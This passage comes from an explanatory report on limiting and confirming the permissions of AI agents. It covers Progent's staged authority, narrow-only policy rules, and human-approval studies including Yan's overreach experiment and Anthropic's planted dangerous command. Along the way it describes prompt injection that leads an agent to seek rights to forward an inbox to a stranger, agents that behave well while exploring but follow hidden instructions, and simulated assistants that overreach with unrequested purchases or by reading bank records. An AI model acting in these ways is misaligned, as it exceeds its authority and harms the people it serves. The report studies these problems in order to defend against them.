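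The same task contains an error of the harmless kind that Sharma and colleagues expect. The user has moved house and wants the standing order for rent changed to a new landlord's account. The slice looks for an existing standing order that already pays the new landlord. For most people who have just moved, it would find none, and the bank would ask about a legitimate change. Two of the researchers checked the slices for all 100 tasks by hand and judged each one faithful. (The task passed, so the test account presumably contained such an order.)

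The researchers made the 634 blocked calls by altering correct runs, so the calls don't measure how often an agent and a website misread a request in the same way. A fairer test would give both of them ambiguous requests and count how often they made the same wrong choice. Websites would need to use a different model from the agent's to get much benefit from a second reading, and they have no obvious way to arrange that.

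### Approved templates and staged authority

A company can limit the damage from any misreading by having people approve templates in advance. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) sets a ceiling on the permissions of each department's agents. The researchers compared sample requests they had generated with these ceilings and found 46 that needed a permission the department's ceiling didn't include. They resolved these cases by widening three ceilings and making two clarifications to company policy. A new set of requests then produced only three conflicts.

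The first ceilings would have wrongly blocked some ordinary work if they had gone into use. Running sample requests was an easy way to find these errors before real employees did. But this method finds only ceilings that are too low, since no request fails because a ceiling is too high. Repeating it often enough could make templates steadily looser. A template that suits a whole department is also much broader than any one task. For example, a stationery ceiling that covers all approved suppliers permits the order from Meridian.

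Staged authority is meant for tasks whose steps nobody knows at the start. Zhou and Zhang propose that the principal first authorise limited exploration, such as reading certain records. Any further permissions need a separate request.

In Progent's main example, a user asks the agent to do what Alice's to-do email says. The first policy permits only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding permission to read mail and post to Slack. A program called a solver determines that the new policy permits more than the old one, so the change waits for approval. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack account, the model restricts posts to that account. The solver determines that this narrows the policy, and the change takes effect at once. If a later email tricks the model into requesting permission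 to forward the inbox to a stranger, that change also waits for approval. On the AgentDojo benchmark, only 6 percent of changes needed approval.

The approver now has to tell legitimate requests for more authority from malicious ones, which is hard because Alice's to-do list and the attacker's message both arrive as emails and both lead to such requests. Progent's approver can be a person or a fixed setting. A setting that refuses every expansion would stop Alice's task, and one that accepts every expansion would remove the protection. The solver's guarantee is also relative to the first policy, so if a model wrote that policy too broadly, the agent can use the extra authority without asking anyone.

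A clean record in the first stage doesn't justify widening the agent's permissions in the second, because an agent that follows hidden instructions could behave perfectly while it explores. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) argues that evidence produced inside an agent's own session can support a decision about its reliability, but that a security claim also needs external evidence, such as an independent audit.

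### Learning limits from past failures

Systems can also add limits after something has gone wrong. In *Organizational Control Layer*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model propose new rules whenever a sales agent broke its policy in a simulated negotiation. Before a new rule took effect, the software replayed three negotiations with hostile buyers and three with ordinary ones, with and without the rule. It kept the rule only if the rule stopped a bad action, left no violations in the trial and blocked no additional safe steps. Rules added this way could never relax the fixed limits.

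Of 26 groups of proposed rules, only three passed, all about privacy. They lowered the share of new negotiations with hostile buyers that had a violation from 57.0 to 31.1 percent. Using one rule from each of the 26 groups lowered it slightly further, to 28.9 percent, but blocked safe steps in six of 45 ordinary negotiations, compared with none for the three that passed. That difference could be due to chance. The sales agent had deliberately weak instructions, so its violation rates are higher than a normal agent's.

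This result is also somewhat circular, because Qwen-plus judged what counted as a violation both when selecting the rules and when measuring their effect. A second experiment avoided this by using ordinary code to identify duplicate orders. The learned rule blocked an order if an earlier one for the same product from the same supplier hadn't arrived, which would have stopped the agent that bought printer paper four times. The agent in the experiment placed a duplicate in all 12 risky cases without the rule and in none with it, and the rule still let all 12 normal orders through.

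Replay works well for that sort of failure, which is easy to recognise, but a shared misreading leaves no recognisable failure to replay. The order from Meridian appears in the log as a successful purchase, and it is recognised as a failure only if the manager notices and complains.

### Letting inferred fields only narrow

The most direct remedy is a rule that inferred fields may narrow authority but never widen it. Let *S* be the set of actions permitted by the stated, resolved and default fields, and let *I*₁ to *I*ₖ be the sets that the inferred fields permit. The software then computes the policy as

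$$P = S \cap I_1 \cap \dots \cap I_k$$

If the labels are correct and the model can't influence *S*, *P* can't extend beyond *S* whatever the model writes, even if an attacker has manipulated the model or the model would gain from a looser limit. The principal is then fully protected if *S* lies inside *U*, which people can check without knowing the model's guesses.

It is hard to decide what *S* should permit when nobody has supplied a value. The manager, for example, gave no delivery address. If *S* permits any address, it extends far beyond *U*, and a model that omits the field leaves the agent free to send the paper anywhere. If *S* permits no address, narrowing it can't add one, and the order can't go ahead. Somebody has to choose a sensible starting set of addresses, such as the company's three offices. Even then, the model can pick the wrong office without breaking the rule, because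 its guess still only narrows *S*.

Software also has to detect when a policy change widens what the agent may do. Progent's overview describes an expansion as a change that permits a strictly larger set of actions. Replacing Alice with a stranger as the only permitted recipient doesn't enlarge the set, but it does permit something new. The safe test is whether the new policy permits anything that the old one didn't. Lee and Lee found that this sort of wording matters. Their conditions for detecting increased privileges, when read literally, missed 33 of 69 text edits that had an effect, but missed none when read as covering any relaxation.

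A comparison of policy texts missed six further edits because they left the text unchanged. They changed only the classification of a data field, which changed what the policy authorised. Similarly, a policy of "approved suppliers only" permits more when somebody adds a supplier to the list. Lee and Lee would treat a change of classification as a change of policy and send it to a human reviewer, but they haven't yet built the registry this requires. They also estimate that a central pool would need one approver for every 20 to 138 participating organisations.

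Claude Code lets other software, such as a security plugin, answer permission prompts on the user's behalf, and those answers can include lasting changes to the policy. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) concludes that a system that can't tell the operator's rules from anyone else's has to protect all of them. It can then accept a change only if no check that reads the policy becomes more permissive. That would also prevent a plugin from loosening a rule it had added itself. If the system recorded who wrote each rule, it could allow that and still protect the operator's rules.

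The narrow-only rule leads to wrong refusals. If a policy has five inferred limits and each is right 95 percent of the time, about 23 percent of tasks will have at least one wrong limit, assuming the errors are independent. Only some wrong limits will block something, as Conseca's requirement for the word "urgent" in the subject line did. The agent may then look for another route, much as agents in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* turned to stronger tools after a failure. Since the model isn't allowed to loosen a limit it guessed wrong, someone else has to, which usually means asking the principal another question.

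## Do people catch mistakes when asked to confirm?

Sending a guess back to the principal helps only if she notices when it is wrong. Two experiments from August 2026 measured how well people block actions an agent shouldn't take. Neither involved confirming an inferred field, so they are only indirect evidence about the office manager and her delivery address.

### Approving things nobody requested

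Yan ran the first study independently of any employer or sponsor and recruited 113 US adults from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which the task required, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, actions beyond the task such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

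One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model reviewed each action first. It allowed eight, blocked none and passed the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the person. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Each rule was "allow", "ask" or "never".

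| | Approved each action (34 people) | Model reviewed first (44) | Wrote their own rules (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Questions per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time deciding, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than those with model review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

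The rules did little to stop overreach, because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask". The people who wrote those rules were asked to confirm 199 overreach attempts and approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow", so a person had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

It isn't clear why people approved more once they had written rules. Some of the gap arises because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category wasn't asked about it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even when automatic blocks count as refusals and automatic executions as approvals, 60 percent of overreach went ahead, compared with 40 percent in the first group. Perhaps people took a question as a sign that the rules were working. In 56 cases, someone was asked about a kind of action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and in 24 of those cases they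 approved it.

The study compares three complete designs, so it can't separate the effect of writing rules from that of other features, such as having only four broad categories. Assignment was random at first, but Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone. The gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among people assigned at random. However, only 16 of them were in the rules group, compared with 34 and 44 in the other groups. Equal random assignment would rarely give such an uneven split, so more people may have dropped out of the rules group.

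An approval in this study also isn't necessarily a mistake. All 31 people who were asked because of their own rules let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and they may well have welcomed the help. The results therefore show how often people let an agent do more than they asked, but not how often they overlook an error.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic ran a more direct test of attention. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

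Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Testers caught six that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943. The testers' catch rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The sample is large and each prompt had a clear right answer, so this is good evidence that people in this situation mostly click through the prompts. The evidence for the comparison with the classifier is weaker. Anthropic makes the classifier and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier blocked, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The testers also had no work of their own to protect, which gave them less reason to read carefully.

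Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop to 5 percent, but the mix of people may also have changed. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the later figure could include more of them unless the timing of the dangerous command was randomized.

How often people catch mistakes depends on the conditions, so the 13.6 percent figure won't hold everywhere. Yan's first group blocked about 60 percent of overreach, but they read short descriptions in plain language and had no other job to do. Anthropic's testers saw commands while trying to finish a coding task. The office manager knows where she wants the paper, which is an advantage that no tester had. But a wrong office address is harder to spot than a dangerous command, because it looks as ordinary as the right one. The classifier's 89 percent wouldn't carry over either, because a model can't recognise the wrong office unless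 something in the request or the records gives it away.

### Why people reject more plans than prompts

Anthropic also reports that in ordinary use, people reject 3 percent of single permission prompts but 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This may be because people examine plans more closely. If so, a policy would be safer presented as one document than as a series of questions.

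The numbers don't require that reading. A plan contains many decisions, and an objection to any of them is a reason to reject it. Suppose people object to 3 percent of individual decisions, independently of each other. The share of 16-decision plans that they reject is then

$$1-0.97^{16}\approx 0.39$$

That matches the observed rate without assuming that people pay extra attention. The decisions also differ. Anthropic notes that most single prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so there is little to object to. People may also reject a plan simply to revise it before work starts, whereas rejecting a command interrupts work already under way. And people who ask for a plan may have harder tasks or already be more careful.

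Measuring how often people catch errors requires planting some, because rejection rates only measure how often people object. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error such as a missing step. Before giving a final judgment, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a second considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

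The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and the researchers conclude that this kind of question works best, but the evidence for that is weak. The difference was statistically significant only against the group that considered changes, not against the people who just clicked "Proceed". But in a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high for the assumptions group as for people who got no question.

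*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A plan doesn't bind the agent the way an enforced policy does, so even a careful review of the plan may not catch what the agent later does.

### A list of the agent's assumptions

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment on whether marking the inferred fields in a policy helps people catch the wrong ones. The closest is *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a small study led by Microsoft researchers. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether an agent had answered research questions correctly. For half the questions, they saw the usual log of the agent's steps and screenshots, and for the other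 half they also saw a list of the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. One participant liked seeing that the agent had picked the most common breed of dog when others were possible.

The list made little difference to accuracy. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly without it and 37 of 48 with it. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers either way, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. With the list, they spent less time on the errors they found, an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. The list also made them more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, raising their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

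This is discouraging for provenance labels, though a study of twelve people can't settle the matter. The new interface also changed several things at once. It put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had assessed as met, even when that assessment was wrong, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks added to the false confidence. A "guessed" label doesn't indicate that a requirement has been met. The participants were also judging answers to somebody else's question, while the manager's situation is closer to judging answers to one's own. Three participants said they disagreed with some of the assumptions and would have changed them if the task had been their own.

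In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), readers were better at telling true statements from false ones when a passage carried a graded score for how well its claims were supported than when it had a plain AI label or no label. This suggests specific labels work better than general ones, but the readers were judging text rather than granting permissions.

Labels can also give people false confidence. Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. A screen that quotes the manager's words "under $200" beside a cap that applies to each order separately could make the cap seem correct in the same way.

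### When a question is worth asking

The decision to ask can be treated as a bet. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, trace this approach to the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who used expected utility to decide when software should offer a service. For one inferred field, let *p* be the chance that the value is wrong, *q* the chance that the person notices a wrong value when asked, *L* the loss that correcting it would prevent, and *c* the cost of asking. The question is worth asking if

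$$p\,q\,L>c$$

Suppose the manager orders a $400 shredder, and the agent guesses which office should get it. The guess is wrong 5 percent of the time, and the company can't recover a shredder sent to the wrong place. If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is 0.05 × $400, or $20 per order.

| Chance that she notices a wrong address | Expected loss that the question prevents | Expected loss that remains |
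|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20.00 | $0.00 |
| 13.6% | $2.72 | $17.28 |
| 5% | $1.00 | $19.00 |

If she needs 20 seconds to answer and her time costs $45 an hour, the question costs 25 cents. Asking her is worth it in all three rows. But at 13.6 percent, asking removes only about a seventh of the risk, so a company that treats her approval as proof of a correct address is still exposed to most of the loss. Looking the address up or buying from a supplier that accepts returns would protect it better.

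Asking a person to confirm an action takes time and may also make them less attentive to the next question. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action at first. After a set number of reviews, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20 percent. When the decline began after 25 reviews, 42 percent of dangerous actions got through if the software sent the reviewer 64 percent of all actions, and 57 percent got through if it sent all of them. Turan acknowledges that this result follows directly from the assumed decline, and no people took part. The assumptions may also be too optimistic, since Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share at the start of a session than Turan's reviewer did at the 20 percent floor.

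Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of this hidden cost. Its testers' catch rate fell by about 12 points over 50 prompts, or 0.24 points per prompt. If the prompts caused the whole decline, and the manager will get 50 more questions that each guard against an expected loss of $20, then one extra question now costs 50 × 0.0024 × $20, or $2.40, in errors she will miss later. That nearly cancels the $2.72 the shredder question saves. A question about a $50 loss with a 1 percent chance of error saves only 7 cents, so it clearly isn't worth asking.

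People who get too many questions may also switch them off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Yan's participants, who faced only 18 actions, mostly chose "ask", but they might have chosen differently after a month of answering such questions.

Asking for confirmation can also delay an order if the manager misreads a correct address and rejects it. In longer tasks, the timing of the question matters because an early error can spoil everything after it. Zhou and colleagues calculated when an agent should stop for confirmation to minimise total time, then tested the schedule with 48 people. It cut completion time by 13.5 percent compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. They did not include losses from mistakes in the model. When ordering a shredder, the agent has to ask before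 the supplier ships it, even if a later moment would be more convenient.

Software can make questions more valuable by screening out those unlikely to reveal an error. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a model judges whether each source sentence states the rule extracted from it, and ordinary rule checks look for other faults. Together they flagged 75 of 714 sentences for human review, and those contained 26 of the 31 real errors. A reviewer who reads only the flagged sentences finds an error in about one of every three, compared with one in 23 if she reads them all, so *p* in the formula rises eightfold. However, she never sees the other five errors. This kind of screening also needs a source sentence to compare with the rule, and there isn't one for the shredder's address.

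### What the confirmation screen could show

Whether people notice an error depends partly on what the screen shows. A summary written from the request repeats what the principal already believes. Suppose the faulty printer-paper policy, which capped each order at $200 but didn't limit the number of orders, also has no field for the product. A summary of the request would read: "Buy printer paper from Hartley for under $200." A summary of the compiled policy would read: "Buy anything from Hartley, any number of times in the next seven days, for under $200 each time. Deliver to Oak Street." The manager has no chance of spotting the problem from the first summary but a fair chance from the second.

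Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, built a tool called PolicySummarizer that works from the policy in this way. It handles the policies that control access to files and services in the cloud:

1. The software converts the policy into an automaton, a mathematical object that accepts exactly the requests the policy allows.
2. It extracts a text pattern that describes those requests.
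3. A language model simplifies the pattern so that an administrator can read it.
4. The software measures how closely the simple pattern matches the exact one, by counting requests. If the match falls below a threshold that the user sets, it shows the exact pattern instead.

In a user study where people reviewed a change to a policy, the tool raised their accuracy on the hardest part of the task from 39 to 93 percent. That is a big effect, but the comparison was with reading the policy's raw code, which is very hard to review. The study didn't compare the tool with a summary of the request. Participants were reading patterns for file names, and a purchase policy would need different wording.

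The fourth step is important because a model's own account of a policy can be wrong. The researchers gave reasoning models a policy and 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed. The models correctly predicted whether a request would be allowed 59 to 68 percent of the time, not far above guessing. Newer models would probably do better, but a check by ordinary software takes little effort and doesn't depend on how good the model is.

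The screen could also separate inferred fields from the others. For the paper order, the cap would appear under "You said" and the supplier under "Looked up". The number of orders and the delivery address would appear at the top, under "Guessed". Where a wrong guess would matter a lot, the software could leave the address blank and offer the company's three offices, so that she has to choose one before the order can go ahead. This would prevent her from approving the address by reflex, but she could still pick carelessly, and the extra effort makes it a poor choice for fields where a mistake matters little. Or the screen could show her a sample order to accept or reject, as TiCoder does with tests.

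None of these layouts is supported by the kind of evidence that PolicySummarizer has. A fair test would plant wrong guesses in people's own requests, show some people the labels and others the same fields without them, and count how many errors each group corrects. It would also count the correct values that people change, because a label is little use if it makes people suspicious of every value.

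### Choosing the points of approval in advance

In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) propose deciding in advance where people should check an agent's limits. They divide the limits on a task into four parts: what the task means, what evidence the agent may use, which methods it may follow, and who has authority to approve what. Each part has a "ratification surface", a point where a person, team or institution can inspect the limits that will bind the agent. The manager could confirm the delivery address, for example, while her company's purchasing department approves the monthly ceiling. Each question then goes to somebody who knows the answer, which should raise *q* more than any rewording of the prompt.

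The proposal also makes missing values visible. In its main example, a user asks an agent to rebook a trip because a meeting has moved. The policy has an entry for the meeting time and tells the model to ask if it is missing, so the model can't fill it in without asking. The agent may act alone on a domestic trip in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200. Any other rebooking goes back to a person, as it would under an escalating constraint. The $200 threshold is a crude version of the rule for when to ask, since it depends on the size of the loss but not on the chance of an error or the chance that someone would notice it.

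Armesto and Kolb, executives at a company that develops systems of this kind, present a framework and report no experiment, but they suggest useful measurements. Ratification burden is the number of seconds people spend on approvals for each authorised action. Escalation precision is the share of questions in which human review changed the outcome or confirmed a boundary where approval was required. The second half of that definition is a weakness because, if the rules require approval for every purchase over $200, a manager who approves them all without reading gives the system a perfect score. Counting how many planted errors she catches would be a better measure.

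Yan's participants could approve a boundary once instead of approving every action, but they mostly didn't use that option. The four categories may have been too broad, since a single rule on spending had to cover both the airport ride and the lounge pass. Yan suggests that software could track what a person approves and propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones. The person would have to confirm that rule too, since it would be another inferred field and, if wrong, would apply to every later message it covers.
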